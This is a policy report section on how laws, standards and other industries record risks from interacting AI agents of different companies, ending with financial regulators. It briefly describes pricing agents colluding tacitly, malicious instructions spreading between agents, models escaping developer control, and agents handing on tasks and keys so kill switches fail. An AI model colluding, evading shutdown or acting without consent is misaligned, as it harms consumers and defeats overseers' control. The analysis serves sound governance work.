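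Developers also keep a description of how each model is built into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". They must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if the office asks. The Code also lists the number of businesses using a model as a possible source of risk.

These records could help with common-cause failures. None of the hundred firms in the earlier example knew which others relied on the same model, but the model's developer would know many of them. The AI Office could request this information from several developers and look for dangerous concentrations. The Code does not require the Office to do so, because its commitments apply only to developers.

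After a serious incident, a developer has between two and 15 days to report to the AI Office, depending on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

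The deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. The report describes the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in them. The Code recognises that this information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", so developers have to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a patient at the small clinic dies because of the antibiotic shortage. The clinic doesn't know that AI agents emptied the wholesaler's shelves, so it has no reason to contact a developer. If the hospital group's and wholesaler's agents run on different models, each developer might at best learn about its own agent's part in the shortage. The AI Office could combine the two developers' reports if both arrived, but only after the patient had died, whereas a risk register is meant to record the risk before that happens.

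### California's law and the companies' own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 is also binding. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, these large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

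These assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", which has two main conditions. First, a "single incident" must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Second, the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
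- escape the control of its developer or user

A malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent could meet both conditions. Tacit collusion probably wouldn't meet either, even if it cost buyers more than $1 billion, because the overcharges would build up over many sales and charging a high price isn't theft. A drug shortage caused by ordering agents wouldn't meet the second condition, no matter how many patients it harmed.

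The law excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Developers therefore can't ignore a risk just because another company's agent is involved. But if a hundred agents each contribute a little to a disaster, every developer could argue that its model's contribution was not material.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information. The report may not show whether several incidents involved the same model, although the office could check.

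SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which developers once wrote voluntarily. If a large developer's framework promised to test its models against competitors' agents, the developer would have to do so. It could also leave such tests out, as long as the framework addressed catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) compares the EU's Code with five company frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions of these three focused on dangerous abilities that a single model might gain, such as helping to make biological weapons or speeding up AI research. None had a separate category for harms from interactions between different companies' agents. The companies revise these documents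 fairly often, so the 2025 versions show their general approach but may not match their current commitments.

Developers usually publish test results in a system card when they release a model, and California accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report. A card can meet the law's requirements without any test involving another company's agent. Adding such tests would not be especially hard. For example, a developer could place its new model in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues used, have it set prices against competitors' models, and report how far prices rose. The developer couldn't test every combination of models, but deployers would learn more from even a few results than from a test of the model alone.

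### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits. The Act can also apply to systems developed outside the EU, according to *AI Act User Friendly Version*, an edition by the law firm VdA. Companies don't yet have to meet the high-risk duties, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

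The "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must keep most of the records. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and document risks throughout the system's life, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development, or by supplying technical information. Like the system boundary that Leveson recommends, this limit leaves out risks that depend mostly on other companies' agents.

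Article 72 goes further by requiring providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale and, where relevant, to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Those other systems can belong to anyone, so this is the clearest binding duty to examine interaction risks in the laws discussed here.

Under Article 72, the provider still makes the first judgement about whether interaction is relevant, and it studies the interaction only once the system is in use. The article also gives it no right to see another company's logs. The provider of a recruitment tool might notice that its own customers all reject the same applicants, but it would struggle to find out that other providers' tools reject them too, the problem Kim and colleagues simulated.

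Deployers have fewer duties. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system, tell the provider about risks they find, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. In the welfare scenario, each department would assess its own agent. A thorough assessment might mention labels that arrive from other departments, but no department would have to assess the whole loop.

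The hospital group's ordering agent and the glove wholesalers' pricing agents are probably not high-risk, because the Act's list does not include ordinary purchasing or the pricing of ordinary goods. The boundaries are not completely settled. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026.

### Voluntary standards

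A deployer outside these laws can still adopt a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Auditors can certify organisations that meet it. An organisation must use its risk assessments to produce a treatment plan, then implement and review the plan's controls, as the compliance company Speeki explains in *Mapping your AI risk landscape*. The related ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, but organisations cannot be certified against it.

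ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an assessment of how an AI system could affect people outside the organisation. The hospital group could use that assessment to record the danger to the clinic's patients. But someone would first have to think of that danger, and the standard doesn't give the hospital group access to the wholesaler's rule for quoting delivery times.

Standards can also be slow to change. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ISO is likely to revise ISO/IEC 42001 about every five years, while AIUC-1, a private standard written mainly for agents built on language models, is revised every quarter. A private standard could therefore add a test of agents from different companies fairly quickly, if customers wanted one.

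In the United States, the main voluntary guide is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Mind The Gap* (2026) notes that the framework does not define agentic AI separately, so agents fall under its general definition of an AI system.

NIST's material is more useful for attacks than for no-fault harms. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates the framework's coverage as moderate across 84 categories, including enforcing trust boundaries when agents communicate. A companion NIST document covers malicious prompts that spread between agents like a computer worm. A company could use both to write a risk register entry about a malicious instruction, but they would help less with an entry about two agents that empty a warehouse when neither is at fault.

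In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative to support industry-led standards for AI agents, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the goal as agents that "interoperate smoothly across the digital landscape". If the initiative succeeds, different companies' agents will probably interact more, but reliable identities would make it easier to record which agents took part.

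### Advice written for agents

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity adapted the NIST framework for agents in early 2026. Its guide, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, is advisory, although PPC Land's detailed article *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) often describes its recommendations as requirements.

The Berkeley researchers recognise that an agent that is safe in isolation can still contribute to harm when it interacts with others. They advise companies to test interactions over several stages, and to compare how a group of agents performs a task with how individual agents perform separate parts of it. This comparison could reveal combined abilities that testing each model alone would miss. They also recommend that companies report incidents to public databases, which would make the information available to companies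 not involved in the incident.

The guide divides responsibilities between developers, vendors, business customers and users. For example, business customers should put safeguards for agents in their contracts and ask vendors how much autonomy an agent has. This works along a supply chain, where each company buys from the next, but the glove wholesalers are competitors and have no contract with each other.

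Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the guide's advice on emergency shutdowns. An agent may already have passed tasks and access keys to other agents, and stopping it does not cancel the tasks or revoke the keys. The article promotes its author's own list of 48 controls, so it isn't neutral, but the objection is sound. The problem is more serious if the other agents belong to another company, because the first company may be unable to stop them.

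Among these documents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the most direct official guidance on interaction risks. IMDA, the government body that oversees Singapore's digital industries, added a section on multi-agent risks in May 2026. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

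IMDA uses the same categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion as Hammond and colleagues. In its example of collusion, which is close to the glove market, pricing agents "used by different organisations" watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones. IMDA also warns that outcomes become harder to test and predict when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't inspect the other organisation's system.

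Most of the recommended controls apply within one organisation. IMDA advises deployers to test agents "individually and together", including what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one. Deployers should log exchanges between agents and review changes that could affect connected systems. For outside suppliers, IMDA suggests clear contract terms, disclosures about what an agent can do, and records of the tools it uses. If these are missing, the deployer should limit the agent's task or reconsider using it.

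This focus may partly come from IMDA's sources. For its list of multi-agent risks, IMDA refers readers to the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, who assumed that one organisation controlled every agent. Pricing agents at competing companies don't fit that assumption, and IMDA does not name anyone who should look for collusion between them.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a sensible process can miss an interaction. Dayos, a business software company, scored every type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent now automatically handles the 60% of requests with the lowest risk. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%.

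If the hospital group used this method, a normal antibiotic order would probably look safe. A mistake in one order would be fairly minor, the wholesaler might take back unopened boxes, and the pharmacist could check the order. All three points would be correct, but the shortage comes from a series of orders and the wholesaler's response to them.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle is again advice, and it appears under testing and deployment.

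### What nobody has to record

| Instrument | Status | Main record-keeper | Boundary | Interaction with other parties' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Binding; the Code of Practice is optional | Developer | Its own advanced models | The Code lists it as a possible source of risk |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Developer | Its own frontier models | Only if it could contribute to a defined catastrophe |
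| Company frameworks | Partly binding through SB 53 | Developer | Its own models | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider; deployers keep logs | One AI system | Analysis after sale, where relevant |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Voluntary standard; guidance | Any organisation | The organisation's own use of AI | No specific test |
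| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Any organisation | Its own AI systems | Mostly as a security threat |
| UC Berkeley's profile | Advice | Developers and deployers | An agent system and its suppliers | Advises testing interactions |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Deployer | Its own agents and suppliers | Names the risk but no owner across companies |

The binding rules for developers cover severe harms from a single company's advanced models. They can cover a harm that involves other agents, but only if the developer can trace enough of it to its own model. Article 72 of the EU AI Act will also require some analysis of how high-risk systems already in use interact with other AI systems.

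Existing guidance covers joint testing, shared logs and named owners mainly within one organisation. A company that runs all the agents can follow the advice from Singapore or Berkeley and record the results in one register. When some agents belong to others, a company can get some of the same information from a supplier by contract, but it has no comparable way to get it from a competitor or a stranger.

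None of these instruments requires anyone to list the companies whose agents depend on the same model or data source, or to test different companies' agents together before they interact. Nor does any of them make anyone responsible for harm that several agents cause together when each is working correctly. Rules for particular industries, such as finance, may fill some of these gaps.

The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services come closest to seeing risks across companies, because both receive reports from several developers. But most of these reports concern individual models or incidents that have already happened, and neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the offices to compile them into a shared register.

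## How do other industries record hazards shared between companies?

Railways, chemical plants, health software and airlines all have hazards that no single company can control, and each has official rules for dealing with them. Most of these rules still have every company keep its own record, but they add a duty to pass on information about hazards or an authority that compares what different companies report.

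### European railways

Suppose a train company buys new trains whose motors give off electrical interference. The track owner uses electrical circuits to detect trains, and the interference could make an occupied stretch of track look empty. The trains and the circuits may each meet their specifications, so this hazard resembles harms that arise between AI agents when none of them is at fault.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) makes one party, the "proposer", responsible for managing the risks of such a change. Here the proposer is the train company, which must take these steps:

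1. Decide whether the change is significant for safety. The criteria are the worst credible outcome, novelty, complexity, how hard the change is to monitor or reverse, and its combined effect with other recent changes. If the change is not significant, the company only has to document why.
2. Define the system, including its boundary and its interfaces with other systems, and write down each party's tasks.
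3. Identify the hazards at each interface jointly with the other companies involved.
4. Enter every hazard in a "hazard record", with its origin, the safety measures and the organisation in charge of controlling it.
5. Have an independent body assess the process and its results. The company may disagree with the assessment but must justify this in writing.
6. Declare in writing that all the identified hazards are under control. The organisation that operates the system then maintains the record.

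If the train company needs the track owner to change the circuits, it transfers the hazard to the track owner, but only if the owner agrees. The hazard doesn't count as controlled in the train company's record until the track owner has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. The train company also can't assign a task beyond the track owner's responsibility and control. This rule should keep risk owners from being accountable for risks they have no authority to control.

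If the two companies can't agree, the proposer has to find a solution, which is a little awkward because the proposer is one side of the dispute. The independent body assesses the work and can criticise the result, but it doesn't settle arguments.

Under another rule, whoever discovers that a safety measure is inadequate must tell the proposer, who tells the organisation responsible for the measure. That organisation must then warn everyone it knows to be affected, including users of other systems that rely on the same measure. The equivalent for a faulty AI model would be a warning to every firm that uses it.

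On paper, this is the most complete of the procedures for shared hazards discussed here, but companies have often avoided it or followed it badly. Jovicic (2018) reviewed the method for the EU's railway agency in *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* and found that companies treated only 2% to 5% of changes as significant. Many misused the distinction between significant and other changes to avoid a formal assessment. No more than 10% to 15% of companies understood the method and applied it correctly.

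The handling of shared hazards was among the worst problems. Companies often left others out of the joint search for hazards, then sent them a list of safety measures at the end of the project. They didn't always explain which risk a measure was for, or check that the recipient had accepted it. A track owner told to fit a filter, but not why, might reasonably remove the filter a few years later. Companies that noticed a risk often felt no duty to tell the only party that could control it. Many hazard records also lacked basic fields, such as who would carry out a measure and by when.

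Jovicic still judged the method effective, because the companies that understood it had good results. That shows the method can work for capable companies, but not that it works across the industry. The evidence is also incomplete, because only 38 of the 115 organisations consulted replied, and these were safety authorities, certification bodies and assessors, not railway companies.

Some practitioners were more positive. Busch, Gjonnes and Tveraaen (2017), in *Common safety method or best practice*, reported that the method was useful, even for changes that were not significant. They used a mostly qualitative approach, which let people other than risk specialists take part.

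In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, written for the same agency, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) said that the rail sector "still struggles" to apply risk-based standards after 20 years of EU legislation. They found that railway companies' risk registers often missed or underestimated crucial threats. They wanted clearer rules and better training but didn't propose changing the core process.

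In June 2026, a committee of EU member states backed a mandate to revise the EU's railway safety methods. One aim is to clarify requirements for companies that share or transfer risks, for example through procurement or maintenance, according to a report on the meeting by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency (*Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet inom*, 2026).

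### Chemical sites that could set each other off

A fire at a fuel depot could rupture a chlorine tank at the plant next door. Safety regulators call this a domino effect, and it is a close physical equivalent of a cascading failure. The depot's managers know how much fuel they store but may not know about the chlorine.

Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, makes a public authority responsible for the first step, identifying sites where an accident would be more likely or more serious because of what is nearby. Companies that store large amounts of dangerous substances already have to tell the authority what they hold, and it uses this information along with inspections and further questions. The authority also gives a company information about its surroundings when the company needs it for this purpose.

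The companies in the group must then exchange enough information for each to take account of the overall hazard in its own safety policy, safety reports and emergency plans, as appropriate. They also cooperate to inform the public and neighbouring businesses that the directive doesn't cover, and to supply information for the authority's emergency plan. In Britain, which has kept similar rules, the authority gives each company in a group the names and addresses of the others. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that companies must also share relevant information with neighbouring sites outside the regulations.

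Under Article 9, the depot and the chlorine plant each amend their own documents instead of keeping a joint register, and there is no procedure for settling disagreements between them. However, neither company has to discover the hazard alone, and neither can stay out of the group by deciding that its site isn't significant. That is an advantage over the railway method, where the party that would have to do the work also decides whether it is necessary.

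There is little evidence on domino groups specifically. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022, counts 11,059 sites under the directive but has no separate section on domino effects. It does show that, on average, authorities inspected 65% of the higher-risk sites at least once a year and scheduled inspections of the rest based on a systematic appraisal of their hazards.

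Joint preparation was less reliable. The directive requires authorities to test the emergency plans for areas around higher-risk sites at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not tested 21% of these plans within the previous three years. Most countries blamed the pandemic, but some mentioned a lack of staff or money, or said they had not received the information they needed for the plans, despite the legal duty to share it.

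### Health software in England

England has two matching safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital, surgery or care provider that uses the product. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that both parties must assess the risks.

The manufacturer looks for ways the product could harm patients, such as by showing a dose in the wrong unit, and appoints a clinical safety officer to oversee this work. The hospital then considers what could go wrong in its own wards, for example if staff copy doses from the new system into an older one. Each keeps its own hazard log. The hospital can start from the manufacturer's documents but can't simply adopt them, because the manufacturer doesn't know how the wards work.

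Two logs are easier to combine if both parties fill them in the same way. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", but Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret these terms very differently. Safehand sells training in the standards, and its evidence is what it hears on more than 25 courses a year. If a manufacturer scores the wrong-unit hazard before counting its on-screen warning and the hospital scores it afterwards, for example, the hazard will look more serious in the manufacturer's log.

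NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* opened both standards, still in their 2018 versions, to consultation until 11 September 2026. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, a weaker duty than a duty to comply. Legal changes in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both these bodies and their IT suppliers. Some suppliers already have little choice but to carry out clinical risk management, because NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a standard for buying IT, makes it mandatory.

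NHS England says the standards have helped to identify and reduce risks, and that manufacturers and care organisations have trained thousands of clinical safety officers. It doesn't give a figure for harm prevented. Between January and July 2025, it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory, but they found important gaps, including AI governance, "complex system interactions" and work that crosses organisational boundaries. They also thought the current ways of checking compliance were insufficient.

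Paired logs suit a single product that passes from a maker to a user. If the hospital group's ordering agent came under the standards, its supplier and the hospital group would each keep a log. The wholesaler's agent has a different supplier and user, so it would appear in neither log unless someone at the hospital group thought to include it. The standards, as NHS England summarises them, also don't name anyone to settle a disagreement between the supplier and the hospital group. The hospital group's main options are to use its contract or refuse the product.

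### Aviation's pooled reports

Aviation starts from incidents and near misses. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report certain dangerous events within 72 hours. Their employer normally has another 72 hours to tell the national authority, which adds the report to a shared European database. To encourage reporting, the authorities leave out the names of the people involved, and the law protects people from punishment for most honest mistakes.

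Analysts from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), national authorities and industry look for patterns in these reports and other data. EASA groups the safety issues they find into "safety risk portfolios", each covering one part of aviation, such as large passenger aircraft or helicopters. It then ranks the issues and, after consulting governments and industry, decides which need action. A European plan assigns that action, which might be a new rule, a research project or a task for national authorities.

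Pooling reports helps because one airline may misunderstand a problem on its own. A crew that loses its satellite position might suspect a broken receiver, but if 20 airlines report the same problem in the same area on the same day, someone is probably jamming the signal. Many companies that each receive one oddly worded message from an AI agent are in a similar position.

A portfolio is the closest of these arrangements to a sector-level register. Its entries describe problems across the industry, so it can include risks that no single airline fully owns. Airlines still need their own safety records and remain responsible for their own flights.

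The portfolios' contribution to safety is hard to measure. Flying is very safe, but aircraft certification, crew training and better equipment all help to explain that. The number of reports is also a poor measure, since it could rise because there are more dangerous events or because people are more willing to report them.

The method also depends on someone noticing a problem. Two pilots who nearly collide usually know it. But the clinic that ran out of antibiotics knew only that the wholesaler had none left, and the hospitals that overpaid for gloves had no incident to report.

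### National risk registers

A national risk register has the widest scope. The UK's, the public version of a classified assessment, covers emergencies such as floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics. Government departments write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and estimate its likelihood and impact. A lead department is responsible for each risk, although many of the causes are outside its control.

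The 2023 register mentioned AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the country, but gave it no scored scenario of its own. The January 2025 edition again concentrated on sudden emergencies. The government covered chronic risks, including those from AI, in a separate analysis later that year.

A national register might list a countrywide shortage of essential medicines, with the health department as the lead. The loop between two ordering agents would be at most one of many possible causes, and a shortage at a single clinic would be too small to include. The register is therefore useful for planning the response to a disaster, but not for finding the faulty arrangement that might lead to one.

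Even a prominent entry may not lead to good preparation. The UK had ranked pandemic influenza among its most serious risks for years before 2020. The public inquiry into Covid-19 found in 2024 that the government had relied too much on that one scenario and had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### Do AI agents fit these models?

These industries mostly deal with known companies, connections that change slowly, and an authority that can refuse permission to operate. Some groups of AI agents have similar features, but others, especially on the open web, may have none of them.

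| Arrangement | What it depends on | Where it could suit AI agents | Where it would struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway hazard record | Named parties that can agree to a transfer | A hospital group and its regular wholesaler | Strangers' agents that meet once |
| Chemical domino groups | An authority that knows what each site holds and where it is | Firms whose agents share a model or data source | Firms that nobody has asked what they use |
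| Paired health standards | One maker and one user of a product | An agent's supplier and its deployer | Agents with separate suppliers and users |
| Aviation risk portfolios | People who notice events and report them | Malicious messages and sudden outages | High prices that look like normal trading |
| National risk register | A department that can lead the response | The failure of an essential service | Many small harms that add up |

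The railway method suits the hospital group and the wholesaler because they know each other, they have a contract, and their agents exchange only orders and delivery times. If the hospital group had acted as proposer before switching on its agent, it would have had to examine that exchange with the wholesaler. Somebody might then have asked how the wholesaler's agent calculated its delivery times. While deliberate connections between different companies' agents remain uncommon, many may be this manageable.

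The method becomes impractical as the number of connections grows. If each of the hundred firms in the earlier example had an agent that dealt with all the others, there would be 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to examine, and with a thousand firms there would be 499,500. Railways also have many interfaces, but an agent can gain a new one each time it opens a web page, far more often than a train company does.

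A register that grouped companies by what they share, as chemical regulators do, would need far fewer entries. One entry could cover a hundred firms that rely on the same model. Deciding which companies count as neighbours would be difficult, though. An inspector can measure the distance between a fuel depot and a chlorine tank, and that distance stays the same. But AI agents are "close" if they trade with each other, read the same data or run on the same model, and any of these links can change within hours without a visible sign.

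The railway test for significance would also work less well if changes were frequent. A company would probably call a few new sentences in an agent's instructions minor, although such an edit reversed the outcome of the medical experiment by Huang and colleagues. To catch small changes that add up, the railway regulation requires proposers to consider recent ones together, but railway companies already classify nearly all changes as not significant. A company that edits its agent's instructions every week would have even more reason to do so.

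It is also harder to say when a risk from AI agents is acceptable. The European Commission gives railway companies three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has already proved safe, or estimate the risk directly. For some technical functions whose failure could directly kill many people, the target is no more than one failure in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous use. Companies have little comparable experience with interacting agents to base such an estimate on. A comparison with an existing pair of agents would hold only while both agents and their operating conditions stayed much the same.

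Many AI agents also operate without oversight from a licensing authority. A company needs permission to run trains, and a safety authority can inspect the company and revoke that permission. Where such an authority exists, it can extend its rules to AI. Britain's rail regulator, for example, plans to update its guidance on the railway method under an AI plan that covers uses such as automated train scheduling, according to Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Plan 2026 for UK Rail and Roads*. Financial regulators have similar powers over banks. A marketplace can set conditions for the agents that trade on it, but nobody controls which agents can use the open web.

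Perhaps the biggest difference is in what the companies want. A train company and a track owner both lose badly from a collision, so both want to find the hazard, even if they argue about who should pay to fix it. The two glove wholesalers make more money when their agents keep prices high, so they are unlikely to identify that hazard together, and a meeting between competitors to discuss how their agents set prices could itself break competition law. The chemical model suits that kind of risk better than the railway one, because an authority collects the information from each company separately and makes the first judgement itself.

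## How do financial authorities track risks from AI agents?

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many governments set up "macroprudential" authorities to look for risks across the whole financial system, while ordinary supervisors check that each bank is sound. A bank can look safe on its own and still add to a crisis if other banks hold the same assets and they all sell at once.

### The Financial Policy Committee

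In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for tracking risks from AI agents. Its members include the Bank's governor and deputy governors, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and several outside experts. The committee monitors household and company debt, banks' capital, borrowing by hedge funds and pension funds, asset prices, and the technology that financial firms depend on. It must publish a report twice a year and give reasons when it uses certain powers, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

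The committee can make banks hold extra capital to absorb losses in a downturn, and it can direct regulators to limit risky mortgage lending. It can also make recommendations to almost anyone, and the UK's two main financial regulators must follow them or explain publicly why they haven't. If an unregulated activity looks dangerous, the committee can advise the Treasury to regulate it.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee used its power to make recommendations after a crisis in September 2022, when UK government bond prices fell sharply. Many pension schemes had invested through funds that used borrowed money, and the fall forced those funds to find cash quickly. They sold bonds, which pushed prices down further and increased their need for cash. The funds were mostly following sensible rules, like the agents in the antibiotic shortage. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds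 to stop the cycle, and in March 2023 the committee recommended that the Pensions Regulator set a minimum level of resilience for such funds. The committee had discussed the funds' need for cash in 2018, but knowing about the risk did not prevent the crisis.

The Bank also tests how firms affect each other. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, describes simulations with several rounds, in which firms respond to a crisis, learn what the others did and respond again. A similar exercise for the hospital group and the wholesaler would probably have exposed their ordering loop by the second round.

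### The Flash Crash and trading halts

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 involved a loop between trading programs. An investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on US shares, with a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to US regulators' report later that year, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, even though few new long-term buyers had appeared. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. A five-second pause in futures trading broke the loop, and prices began to recover.

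Experts still disagree about how much of the fall this one program caused. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that also contributed.

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 was slightly smaller than the 10% needed to trigger one. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

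A trading halt controls an interaction risk without anyone having to find a faulty program, because the exchange only has to watch the price. But the halt comes after much of the damage, since investors who sold during the first 7% of the fall have already lost money.

### What officials said about AI agents in 2026

In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). At a European Central Bank conference on 30 June, Breeden said trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but thought this could change quickly. If agents then responded to the same trigger in the same way, they could deepen a market fall. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations to learn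 which features of an agent lead to this herding. It is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. This was a topic for research, not yet a proposal. Seers, reporting for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interpreted the speech as a call for bespoke AI regulation. Breeden said more cautiously that better governance "may be needed" because existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and people can't realistically approve every action.

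A switch that stopped only faulty agents would be harder to build than an ordinary halt, because someone would first have to identify which agents were faulty. Stopping every AI agent would be simpler, but it could remove many of the buyers.

Breeden was more immediately worried about cyberattacks, and argued that authorities should assign a higher likelihood to several firms failing at once and consider whether one firm should be able to take over another's basic services in an emergency.

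Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react alike, and that a flaw in those models could disrupt markets more widely. Like Breeden, he noted that few firms yet used generative AI to trade autonomously.

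Barr also warned that customers' agents could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, move deposits at once, and cause "runs that unfold in minutes" (Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Bank runs are already fast without AI. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits.

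This harm also wouldn't require a faulty agent, because each customer benefits from withdrawing early. Deposit insurance gives small savers less reason to withdraw, but an agent looking for a higher interest rate might move insured money too.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and customers' habit of leaving their money where it is as reasons why bank runs by AI agents are unlikely soon. However, Barr reported that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts but could not verify whether the customers had agreed.

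### Counting shared suppliers

International bodies have begun to work out what authorities should measure. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, published a list of direct and indirect indicators of AI use and the weaknesses it may create. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the areas these indicators cover include dependence on outside suppliers, correlations between markets, cyber threats and the management of AI models. The report also includes a case study of AI suppliers, covering how essential each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could switch.

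Financial authorities find it difficult to collect data on AI adoption. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption* notes that many authorities are at an early stage, have no agreed definition of AI, and struggle to judge which AI services are critical. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) began consulting on good practice for financial firms that adopt AI.

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority shows how often UK financial firms named the same suppliers. The three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named. The top three accounted for 44% among model providers and 33% among data providers. The survey predates most AI agents, and it counts how often firms named a supplier, not how much business would stop if that supplier failed.

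The EU has gone further. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report it to their supervisors. In November 2025, European authorities used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical, which put them under direct oversight. The registers let authorities combine separate records and find a common dependency, which the hundred firms in the earlier example had no way to do. But the registers are organised by contract, so they may not show which model and data each agent uses.

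The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. The ESRB (2026) describes its mandate as identifying and mitigating systemic risks, but its warnings and recommendations are not binding. Its scientific advisers examined 11 features of AI, and Banque de France's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* lists five that might significantly amplify systemic risk: concentration among suppliers, similar models, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust and speed. A register would have to turn these mechanisms, like Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, into specific scenarios.

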